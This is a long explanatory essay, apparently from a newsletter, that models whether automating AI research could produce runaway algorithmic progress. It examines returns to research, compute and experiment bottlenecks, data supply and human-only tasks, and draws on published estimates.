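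Human contributors to the same competition have found improvements that are useful well outside it. In October 2024, one of them introduced Muon, a new method for adjusting a network's numbers during training, which cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Developers have since used Muon to train much larger models, including Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. So work on a narrow, well-defined task can lead to a general advance, but the agents' improvements have so far been mostly specific to this competition.

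METR also chose NanoGPT partly because progress on it is regular and easy to score. METR's method works poorly where months of effort lead to an occasional breakthrough, and many parts of AI research have no agreed score. Good results on tasks like NanoGPT therefore can't show whether an agent would choose a fruitful question or recognise an important result that nobody had asked for.

Researchers disagree about how much of this ability will follow from success on checkable tasks. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought told Transformer that an AI which quickly mastered many different digital tasks would probably have found an efficient way of learning that it could apply elsewhere. Tom Reed, formerly of the Centre for the Governance of AI, replied that skills such as judging which research is promising take real-world experience, and that much of the data needed to teach them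 doesn't exist yet. AlphaZero's success with self-play can't settle the disagreement, because it could generate as many games as it needed and the rules determined who won each one.

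## When does self-improvement outrun diminishing returns?

In the apple-picking model, growth runs away if every round of improvements brings a larger round within reach. Economists have a more general equation for this condition. Charles Jones published it in 1995 as a model of how research raises productivity in a whole economy, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. With A for algorithmic efficiency and R for research effort, it reads

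yearly improvement in A = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

The constant δ sets the starting speed. The exponent λ measures how well added effort pays at any one moment. It is usually below 1, because researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and has nothing to do with the β in the Chinchilla formula. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate in proportional terms:

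growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β

Each time efficiency doubles, the growth rate from the same research effort falls by a factor of 2^β. Suppose β is 0.5, a company keeps its research effort constant, and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. The second then takes 17 months, the third 24 and the fourth 34. If β were 0, constant effort would produce constant growth. If it were negative, each discovery would make the next one easier, and progress would accelerate without any help from AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors that find β well above 0, which means steady growth requires ever more research.

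Efficiency keeps growing at the same rate only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β, so each doubling of efficiency requires β/λ doublings of research effort. Each doubling of effort therefore supports λ/β doublings of efficiency, a ratio called the return to research, *r*. If β is 0.5 and λ is 0.4, *r* is 0.8, and a company has to multiply its research effort by 2.4 for every doubling of efficiency to maintain that rate. If λ is 0.6 instead, *r* is 1.2, and the company has to multiply its effort by only 1.8.

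### When AI supplies the research

So far the research effort has come from outside. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* works out what happens if AI takes over the research entirely while the number of chips stays fixed. Suppose the AI researchers discover how to run the same model on half the computing. The company can then run twice as many of them, so research effort doubles along with efficiency. Replacing R with a constant *c* times A gives

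growth rate of A = δ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, meaning *r* is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises. Each doubling of efficiency doubles research effort, but steady growth needs only 1/*r* doublings of effort, so the surplus makes the next doubling of efficiency faster. If *r* is below 1, one doubling of effort is too little and growth slows. Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1, and Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, stress how uncertain these estimates are.

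Under this equation, each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Throughout the table, β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months. Ten doublings make the algorithms about a thousand times as efficient.

| Who does the research | *r* | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of people | Any | 17 months | 4 years | 23 years | 75 years |
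| AI, λ = 0.4 | 0.8 | 12.9 months | 15.8 months | 22.4 months | 13.9 years |
| AI, λ = 0.5 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| AI, λ = 0.6 | 1.2 | 11.2 months | 9.1 months | 6.4 months | 7.5 years |
| AI, λ = 1 | 2 | 8.5 months | 3 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |

With an *r* slightly above 1, growth would speed up gradually. At an *r* of 1.2, each doubling is 7 percent shorter than the last, and the doubling time takes seven and a half years to fall by about half. At an *r* of 0.8, each doubling is 7 percent longer. About three years in, the most recent doubling would have taken 10.4 months in the first case and 13.8 in the second. Measurements of algorithmic efficiency are rough enough that a company might not know which case it was in. With an *r* of 2, by contrast, each doubling is 29 percent shorter than the last, and the tenth takes about two weeks.

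In the row for an *r* of 0.8, progress slows down and doesn't meet any definition of runaway growth, yet the thousandfold gain arrives in 14 years, compared with 75 for a fixed group of people. That comparison is imperfect because AI companies have been expanding their research groups quickly. Still, people who argue about whether *r* is above or below 1 can easily overlook how much automated research would achieve in either case.

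The value of *r* also does not determine how quickly doubling times change. If λ were 0.12 and β 0.1, *r* would still be 1.2, but each doubling would be only 1.4 percent shorter than the last. The speed-up depends on the difference between the two exponents, while *r* is their ratio. With constant exponents, any *r* above 1 produces infinitely many doublings in a finite time, about 15 years in the table's fourth row and 3.4 years in the fifth. Self-sustaining acceleration and an intelligence explosion in the strict sense are therefore equivalent in this equation, though they need not be if the exponents change along the way.

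### Three links in the loop

The step from efficiency to research effort assumed that efficiency was measured by the computing needed to *run* a model, but most data describe the computing needed to *train* one. A better training method gives a company a more able model for the same training budget. It doesn't directly let the company run more copies, so someone has to measure how much the extra ability adds to research. Epoch AI therefore warns that an *r* of 1 is no longer an exact threshold when the estimate comes from data on training efficiency, as its own estimate for computer vision does.

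Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by following an improvement all the way round the loop. More efficient algorithms make models more able, more able models add to research effort, and the added effort makes the algorithms more efficient. The acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × response of research effort to ability × response of ability to efficiency > 1

The two responses are elasticities. Suppose a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises ability by 2 percent, and each percent of ability adds 0.3 percent to research effort. Effort then rises by 0.6 percent, which, with an *r* of 1.2, produces a further efficiency gain of 0.72 percent. This is less than the original 1 percent, so the gains shrink with each round. If each percent of ability added 0.5 percent to effort instead, the further gain would be 1.2 percent and growth would accelerate. When the two elasticities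 multiply to 1, the condition for acceleration reduces to *r* above 1.

The return to research is the part we can learn most about from history. Over a period of steady growth, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Nobody can observe research effort directly, so Cunningham and colleagues propose averaging the growth of its inputs, weighted by what companies spend on each. For example, if 60 percent of a research budget goes to experiment compute that triples every year and 40 percent to staff that doubles every year, effort grows about 2.6-fold a year. The weighting is right if companies spend sensibly, so that an extra percent of an input matters twice as much when they spend twice as much on it. Applying the estimate to research done by AI also assumes that AI effort builds on existing algorithms in the same way as human effort, because the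 record so far comes almost entirely from people.

The response of ability to efficiency is the best measured of the three, because researchers can estimate it from scaling laws if doubling efficiency is as good as doubling training compute. The scale chosen for ability cancels out, because a scale that doubles this response halves the response of research effort to ability.

The remaining question is how much total research effort rises as AI ability improves, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no usable evidence on this. In surveys, researchers estimate how much faster they work with AI than without it, but the condition depends on how much more a slightly better model would help. Research effort also includes experiments, which an AI that is better at programming doesn't necessarily speed up.

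One indirect way to estimate how much AI labour contributes to research is to look at spending. If AI labour accounts for 20 percent of a company's research spending, 1 percent more AI labour adds about 0.2 percent to its research effort. A better model counts as extra AI labour because one copy of it can do the work of several copies of its predecessor. The table shows how large AI labour's share of spending must be for acceleration to sustain itself, depending on *r* and on how many old copies a new one is worth after algorithmic efficiency doubles once.

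| Return to research, *r* | AI share needed if one new copy is worth two old ones | AI share needed if it is worth four |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | More than 100% (impossible) | 63% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 83% | 42% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |

Older estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues imply a value of roughly two to four copies, though they combine studies of different tasks and model generations. Companies don't publish the share of their research budget that goes to running AI researchers. Even so, the table shows that an *r* above 1 is neither enough nor necessary. An *r* of 1.2 has no dramatic effect while AI labour is a small part of research, and an *r* of 0.8 can be enough if better models are worth much more than extra copies.

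### Why full automation is not enough

Even when AI does all the research, growth slows if *r* is below 1, and having to wait for experiments can raise that threshold. Suppose a company spends 60 percent of its research budget on experiment compute, and AI replaces every human researcher. AI labour is then at most 40 percent of research spending. If the company's supply of chips is fixed, *r* would have to exceed 2.5 for growth to accelerate, or 1.25 if each doubling of efficiency made one new copy worth four old ones.

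These shares will also change as AI improves. When two inputs depend heavily on each other, adding more of only one helps less and less. A company with ten times as many AI researchers but the same computing power for experiments would gain less from the next tenfold increase in researchers. The condition can therefore hold for a time and then fail. It can also start to hold later than expected, because each gain in ability counts for more as AI takes on more kinds of research work.

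A similar change can happen inside the training process, and it is one cause of the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect. If training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, then doubling that process's efficiency raises overall efficiency by a third. A second doubling raises it by a fifth, and a third doubling by a ninth. Improvements to that process might come faster and faster while their effect on overall efficiency shrinks toward zero. Growth would pick up again only if AI learned to improve the other process.

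Outside observers could easily mistake such a spurt for runaway growth. Early on, every measurement would match that forecast, and the product of the three terms really would be above 1. To judge whether the acceleration would last, observers would need to know which parts of training were improving and how much of the total cost those parts still made up.

### Cheaper AI labour and fewer human-only tasks

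Another weakness of measuring research effort with a single number is that it implies enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. According to the Jones equation, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. By the same reasoning, a company could make up for a mediocre model by running more copies of it.

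Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, of which AI can do some and only people can do the rest. AI progress can make AI labour cheaper, so that the same chips do more work on the tasks AI already handles, which he calls efficiency. It can also shrink the share of tasks that only people can do, which he calls capability. His distinction is unusual in that writing better code for the same money counts as efficiency, and only doing a new kind of task counts as capability.

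The tasks depend on one another, so progress on some of them can't fully make up for neglect of others. A number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, expresses how far it can. At 0, research needs every task in fixed proportions, and at 1 or above a shortage in one place is no lasting obstacle. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from an Epoch AI model of automation. Applying his formula to a company with 100 human researchers gives these results:

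| AI labour, in researcher equivalents | Share of tasks AI can do | Total research capacity, in researcher equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 200 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 430 |
| Unlimited | 50% | 590 |
| 100 | 90% | 200 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 1,100 |

If people still have to do half the tasks, ten times as much AI labour barely doubles the company's capacity, and no amount of AI labour raises it above the equivalent of 590 researchers. Raising the share of tasks AI can do from 50 to 90 percent doesn't increase capacity by itself. The company has more freedom to choose who does what, but still has only 200 researchers' worth of labour. When AI labour and the share of tasks AI can do both increase by these amounts, capacity rises more than fivefold.

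Growth can accelerate indefinitely only if both channels are strong enough, because the weaker one determines growth in the long run. Each time the total research done so far doubles, the AI labour that a fixed stock of chips can supply must more than double, which is the earlier condition that *r* be above 1, applied to the cost of running AI. The ceiling that human-only tasks put on research must also more than double. If σ is 0.61, the ceiling doubles each time the human-only share of tasks falls by 24 percent, for instance from 40 percent to about 30 and then to 23. If σ is 0, the share must halve for the ceiling to double.

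Runaway growth doesn't require full automation under these conditions. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some of the tasks, but their share can shrink fast enough that it never holds research back for long. This makes the dispute over Lambert's use of Amdahl's law more precise. When σ is 0, the ceiling is exactly the one Amdahl's law gives. Lambert's friction prevents runaway growth if the human share shrinks too slowly compared with the rising difficulty of research, so no fixed percentage of human work is safe or dangerous in itself.

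Tadepalli's result concerns the long run, whereas Cunningham and colleagues describe whether growth accelerates at a given moment. In an appendix, they add a second loop, in which AI makes models cheaper to run and the company uses the savings to run more AI researchers. The strengths of the two loops add up, so the second could push growth over the threshold even if the main one fell short. This is compatible with Tadepalli's model, in which research also responds to both channels for a while. As the stronger channel outgrows the weaker one, the weaker one gradually becomes the main limit. A company could therefore see growth accelerate from cheap AI labour for some time before human-only tasks held it back. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that the loop through cheaper labour is weak at present, because METR's agents gained little on the NanoGPT task after spending a few thousand dollars.

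Tadepalli's conditions are hard to check. Companies have begun to list and rate research tasks, but they have not published enough detail to show how fast the share of tasks that only humans can do is shrinking. He therefore estimates this rate from models' time horizons. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer, and he uses METR's tasks to estimate how research work is spread over tasks of different lengths. On his central estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that people still had to do. He attributes just under half of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more training compute, which his model holds fixed.

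The 60 percent figure depends on only 15 of the 96 tasks in the sample, the ones that took people more than four hours. If he fits the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour, the figure falls to about 30 percent. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, and OpenAI's internal results already give reason to doubt that success on them carries over to research. Long tasks without clear goals may still need people well after the time horizon exceeds their length. Nobody has measured σ for AI research, so the 0.61 is a guess borrowed from elsewhere.

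With these inputs, both channels clear the threshold in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, though he says this share is not a probability. Efficiency is the weaker channel in 80 percent of the simulations. That ranking may be less secure than it looks, because the capability channel's strength depends heavily on the time horizon. If the human-only share shrinks much more slowly in real research than on METR's tasks, tasks that only people can do would become the limit instead.

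### What the equations leave out

The most serious omission is experiments. Epoch AI points out that the simple loop treats thinking as the only input to progress, and that it overstates the case for a runaway if improvements also require experiments whose computing needs don't fall. Tadepalli's model has the same gap, because its "compute" covers only the computing power used to run AI researchers. His two conditions therefore only test whether AI labour could sustain an acceleration if nothing else ran short. The three-part condition of Cunningham and colleagues allows for experiments, but only through how strongly research effort responds to ability, which is the number they know least about.

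Training compute could also limit progress, because many algorithmic improvements work only in large training runs. Tadepalli cites a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that breaks down a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Improvements whose benefit grows with the size of the training run multiplied efficiency by about 2,700, and everything else multiplied it by only about 2.6. Cunningham and colleagues sketch an extreme case in which better algorithms raise ability only up to a level set by training compute. An automated laboratory with fixed chips would then stop improving at that level, whatever its return to research. They note that this case may be unrealistic, because researchers may have found methods suited to large training runs only because their companies kept building larger computers. An AI system confined to a fixed stock of chips would have a strong incentive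 to look for methods that work well on those chips.

Some omissions make a runaway look less likely than it is. In Tadepalli's model, AI can take over a task from people, but if it becomes far better than any person at choosing research directions, the model counts this only as cheaper labour on that task, even though better choices might raise the value of every experiment. The model also keeps the human-only share above zero. If that share reached zero, the capability condition would disappear and only the efficiency condition would remain. All the calculations above also hold the number of chips fixed, although better AI earns money that can buy more of them.

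The equations also assume that every improvement takes effect immediately, but a company has to train and test a new model before the model can do any research. As with the nuclear reactor, such delays would affect the dates in the table of doublings more than whether self-improvement outruns diminishing returns.

The constant exponents are harder to defend over long stretches. Holding β fixed through a thousandfold gain in efficiency assumes that ideas get harder at the same rate throughout, including in parts of the subject that nobody has reached. Past data can't confirm this, because they come from years when people did the research and had more computing for their experiments every year. Anyone estimating *r* from that period may credit researchers with progress that the extra computing made possible.

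## Is AI research getting harder, and what else could hold it back?

In many fields, steady progress has taken more and more researchers. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb documented this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They measured research productivity, the yearly rate of progress divided by the amount of research behind it. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chan, Winter and colleagues note the same pattern in farming and drug development in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

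The 18-fold fall in productivity is weaker evidence against runaway growth than it seems. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times over those four decades, while research effort doubled only a little more than four times. That gives a return to research, *r*, of nearly 5, far above 1. Each doubling in transistors took only about 16 percent more researchers than the one before, but these increases compounded over many doublings.

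Even with so high a return, chip progress did not become runaway growth. Better chips run better design software, as Chan and colleagues point out, but people still did most of the research, so the feedback was weak. The figure of 5 is also too high for a company with a fixed stock of equipment, because Bloom's team measured effort by research spending, which pays for both equipment and people, and both grew. The evidence from older industries therefore does not settle whether AI research gets harder fast enough to cancel the help that better AI provides.

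### Estimates for software and AI

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) studies Stockfish, an open-source chess program that volunteers have updated frequently since 2013. New versions need less computing to play at the same strength, so the program's history provides a detailed record of algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency made one large jump in 2020, when the developers added a neural network. According to Tadepalli, the study's estimate of *r* for chess is 0.83, below the threshold of 1.

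Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They compare the pace of software progress in several areas of AI and computer science with the growth in the number of researchers, and find that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, with *r* between 1 and 4.

Ho and Whitfill first estimated *r* using the number of published papers in each field as a stand-in for research effort, which gave central estimates above 1. For language models, they then used OpenAI's inputs after the release of ChatGPT. The company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If computing made up two thirds of research spending, as they guess, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold, so *r* is 0.96.

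| Field and measure of research effort | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Language models, OpenAI's computing and staff | 0.96 | None given |
| AI in general, staff at leading companies | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The last row is Tadepalli's own estimate. He measures effort by staff alone, and puts staff growth at about 2.4-fold a year. If effort had grown 3.2-fold, as in Ho and Whitfill's second method, his *r* would fall from 1.07 to 0.80. Both measures of effort are defensible, so the choice between them is enough to move the estimate across the threshold.

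Neither a narrow nor a broad count of papers is a good measure of the research behind language models. Ho and Whitfill point out that these models use residual connections, a way of passing information past some of a network's layers, which came from computer vision. A count of papers on language misses that work, but adding every vision paper would include a lot of research that never helped language models. Bloom's team had the same problem when they wanted to study the falling price of light, because they could not put together a record of all the research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that had contributed to it.

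Erdil and colleagues add that narrow measures of effort often grow much faster than broad ones, because a new field starts with few people. To measure effort on chess engines, for example, one could count only the people working on the best engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs. The data aren't enough to determine which count is right. Often, no measure of effort explains past progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference.

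The exponents behind these values of *r* are another reason for caution. Ho and Whitfill's estimates of λ, the exponent on research effort, average 1.40 across three fields of AI. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, but λ should be below 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge the problem and hope that the ratio of the exponents is more reliable than either exponent alone.

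The estimates of *r* also have likely errors in both directions. Including university researchers, whose numbers and computing have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies, would raise the estimates. So would counting progress in post-training, which Chan and colleagues say most of the estimates neglect. But the estimates based on papers or staff leave out the growth in computing, which probably makes them too high for a company with a fixed number of chips. Chan and colleagues think the evidence suggests that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion. That is a fair reading of the central estimates based on papers, but the evidence as a whole is too weak to say with much confidence whether *r* is above or below 1.

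### How fast algorithms have improved

Researchers also disagree about how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown. They usually infer it by estimating how much a model should have improved from extra training compute alone and attributing the rest of the improvement to better algorithms. Any error in the estimate for compute therefore carries over to the estimate for algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues collect the main estimates of how fast AI training is becoming more efficient. Anson Ho and colleagues calculated in 2024 that efficiency in pre-training had tripled every year. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found slower progress in pre-training, at 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. For the whole training process, Parker Whitfill and colleagues estimated 3.5-fold a year in 2025, and Ho's estimate, published in 2026, is about tenfold.

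Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has also tripled every year. The table shows the *r* that each estimate of efficiency growth implies under that assumption.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pre-training, small models | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold | Pre-training, largest models | 0.83 |
| 3-fold | Pre-training | 1.0 |
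| 3.5-fold | Whole training process | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | Whole training process | 2.1 |

The bottom row may overstate *r*. If companies achieved the tenfold growth partly by spending much more on post-training and data, their research effort probably more than tripled. Combining the newest figure for progress with an older figure for effort would be a mistake.

All these figures are for training a model. For running one, Tadepalli uses an estimate based on the prices of open models that reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. By this estimate, the computing needed to run a model at that level fell about 3.2-fold a year, not counting gains from better hardware. Because this figure comes from few models over a short period, he averages it with three estimates for training and gets 2.5-fold a year.

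The result of his simulations depends more on this number than on his five other inputs combined. In the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, none produced a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest. He calculates that knowing the true rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24 percent.

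### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach's two figures differ because many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training compute is high but fairly small ones when it is low, according to Chan and colleagues.

This makes past progress hard to interpret. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed for a small training run but cuts it tenfold for a run a thousand times as large. A company adopts the method and then gradually increases its training runs a thousandfold. Its measured algorithmic efficiency rises another fivefold, even if its researchers discover nothing new. The usual calculation would attribute the whole gain to research, but part of it would not have happened if the company had stopped buying chips.

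The extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues sketch, in which training compute caps ability, has the formula

ability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles ability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to a million adds nothing, because the company lacks the computing to use the better algorithms. If it then doubled its compute to 200, ability would jump to 40,000.

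Real algorithms are unlikely to hit such a sharp limit. A company with a fixed number of chips would also have reason to look for methods that suit small training runs, as university labs already do to some extent. But until someone measures progress at a constant scale, this issue makes the estimates of *r* for language models more likely to be too high than too low.

### Cheap thinking and scarce experiments

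If AI could do the work of researchers, a company might soon have far more researchers than it had computing power to run their experiments. How much the extra researchers would speed up research depends on whether labour and computing are substitutes, meaning that plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other, or complements, meaning that a shortage of either holds research back.

Suppose research effort is an average of labour (L) and experiment compute (C), and both start at 1. With an arithmetic mean, (L + C)/2, they are perfect substitutes. With a harmonic mean, 2/(1/L + 1/C), they are complements. The geometric mean, √(L × C), lies between the two. The table shows how research effort changes when labour grows and compute stays at 1.

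| Labour | Effort, harmonic mean | Effort, geometric mean | Effort, arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 50.5 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

With the harmonic mean, a company with infinitely many researchers would get only twice as much done as before, whereas with the arithmetic mean they could make up for any shortage of chips. The columns hardly differ when labour doubles, so we can learn little from experience with small changes about what a hundredfold increase would do.

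*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution, to try to find out which case applies to AI. σ is 0.5 for the harmonic mean, 1 for the geometric mean and infinite for the arithmetic mean. The method relies on how companies respond to prices. If the price of computing halves relative to wages, a company should increase its computing per employee by a factor of 2^σ, which is about 1.4 if σ is 0.5 and 4 if σ is 2.

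The data consist of 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. A simple calculation puts σ at 2.58, so labour and computing look like strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers may need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. In this version, they divide research compute by the compute of such a run. The largest runs grew so fast that the cost of one of these experiments rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, research needs labour and experiments in fixed proportions, so adding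 researchers without adding experiments would produce no extra progress.

The contradictory results come from the same poor data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they used a press report about OpenAI's 2024 spending to assume that it was always one third as large as training compute. The estimate that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing that year implies that it was nine times as large. An error in the ratio would affect the results only if the true ratio changed over time.

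This assumption weakens the second result most. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of large experiments a company can run never changes, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. The calculation then has to measure how companies trade labour against an input that is constant by assumption. The first result is also uncertain, because it falls from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing differently, which would make labour and computing weak complements.

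If σ is below 1, then in Whitfill and Wu's model a fixed supply of experiment compute eventually prevents runaway growth whatever the value of *r*, unless ideas become easier to find. If σ is exactly 1, growth can still run away, but only the part of research effort that comes from labour responds to better AI. Ho and Whitfill put that part at one third, which would reduce their estimates of *r* from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. Before this reduction, *r* would have to be above 3 for growth to run away.

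### Can researchers get by with small experiments?

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips could run more experiments as AI improves. But Whitfill and Wu note that the same algorithms make the largest training runs more effective too. If a new idea has to work in the company's best model, and that model uses all the available training compute, the number of full-size tests stays the same.

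The dispute therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at one thousandth of full size is reliable, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu show that this reduction in compute makes no difference in the long run if it stays constant. It has to keep growing, for instance because AI systems get better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

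Scaling laws give good reason to think that researchers can often use small experiments to predict how well a larger model will perform, at least in how accurately it predicts text. Muon, the training method from the NanoGPT competition, also worked at a much larger scale. But one success is little evidence of how often ideas that look promising at small scale fail at larger scale, and Gundlach's results suggest that the most valuable ideas may look unimpressive in small tests.

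Ho and Whitfill think controlled experiments would do more to settle the question than further analysis of past data. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much progress each group makes. They also propose testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. The second experiment would be difficult because only a few companies can afford a training run at the largest scale.

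Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents instead of people in such experiments, which would be cheaper. It would be cheaper still to survey research managers, asking how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both. But on the three averages above, doubling the researchers raises effort by 33, 41 or 50 percent, and few managers could tell these apart. An experiment that gave a team a hundred times as much AI labour, with the same computing for experiments, would be far more informative.

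### Where the training data comes from

AI companies also need data to train on. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". He means that much of what looks like better algorithms comes from better filtering of the text used in pre-training and from the examples and exercises that companies create for post-training. If he is right, an automated laboratory could think of better training methods and still lack the data it needs.

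Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering pre-training text brings a one-time gain, because a company can remove the bad text only once. They expect the supply of post-training data to respond better to money and automation. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of algorithmic progress also conflicts with Millidge's view. They concluded that most improvements let models learn more from the same data. If so, better algorithms would relieve a data shortage. Ho and Whitfill would also like to see a controlled experiment that separates the two effects, which nobody has done yet.

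Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of human-written text on the internet will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of AI progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are more capable than they are. Companies therefore use synthetic data, which is produced by models. For example, a model can attempt many mathematics problems, and the company trains the next model on the answers that pass a check.

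The method depends on how accurately the answers are checked. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a hard problem and two are right. If the check accepts both right answers but also 5 percent of the wrong ones, about five wrong answers get through, and more than two thirds of the new training data is wrong. If half the attempts had been right, the same check would have produced data that was only about 5 percent wrong. Synthetic data therefore works best where answers are easy to verify or the model is already fairly good.

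Much of AI research suits this method, since an agent can change a program, run it and see whether training gets faster. Davidson also argues that AI systems could come to need far less data. He told Transformer that people show this is possible, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than Waymo's cars needed. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the teenager has already spent years learning how objects and people move, but even a whole childhood provides much less experience than Waymo's fleet has had.

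Other skills are harder to practise this way. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds simulated exercises for AI companies. Some train models to resist instructions that attackers hide in the text a model reads. Designing these exercises takes experts in such attacks, and McIntyre says there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". He warns that building exercises too quickly will produce "slop".

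Tom Reed, who expects data to slow an intelligence explosion, thinks that even very ambitious efforts to collect data would take a long time. He suspects that if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, an AI would need months of recordings to begin learning the job, and the first attempt would fail. AI companies have strong reasons to overcome such problems. They already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and, according to guesses reported in Transformer, use about 20 percent of their computing to produce data. They can pay for more attempts, but more spending wouldn't get the results of a two-year project in a month.

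The shortage of data is therefore likely to affect some abilities much more than others. It is a weak reason to doubt that AI will get better at speeding up code, but a stronger reason to doubt that AI will soon learn to run a long research programme, where results arrive late and it is hard to tell which decision caused them.

### The part of the work that stays slow

Until AI learns such skills, people have to supply them. By Amdahl's law, if a company can't speed up a tenth of its research, its research as a whole can become at most ten times faster.

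The same limit applies to a company that runs many projects at once. Suppose its researchers spend a tenth of their time choosing what to study, and AI takes over everything else. They can then spend all their time choosing and direct at most ten times as many projects. Their judgement becomes the bottleneck, much as code review did at Anthropic.

The limit is less strict if extra work elsewhere can partly replace the slow part. For example, a company with little good judgement could try many more ideas and keep the ones that succeed. Tadepalli's formula gives an estimate of how much this could matter. Here σ measures how well one research task can replace another, and the last column uses 0.61, a value Tadepalli borrowed.

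| Share of tasks only people can do | Maximum gain, fixed proportions | Maximum gain, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 35 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 5% | 20 times | 2,200 times |

A company would need almost unlimited AI labour to approach the figures in the last column, and trying many more ideas would also take computing power for experiments. The table mainly shows that if a tenth of the work still needs people, the limit could be ten or several hundred, depending on σ.

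Even the lower limit allows a large burst of progress, since a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. But if the human share then stayed the same, the speed-up would fade, which rules out runaway growth. With β at 0.5, as in the earlier table of doublings, progress would slow to its original pace once algorithmic efficiency had risen a hundredfold. If efficiency had been doubling in 12 months before the speed-up, that hundredfold rise would take a little over two years, compared with almost 22 years without the speed-up.

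The share of work that needs people is unlikely to stay fixed. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems can sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will succeed, though OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers complete in hours or days. They also cite a theoretical result that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could lead to explosive growth even if some tasks remain hard to automate. They note that there is little evidence about which tasks those will be or how much they will delay the rest.

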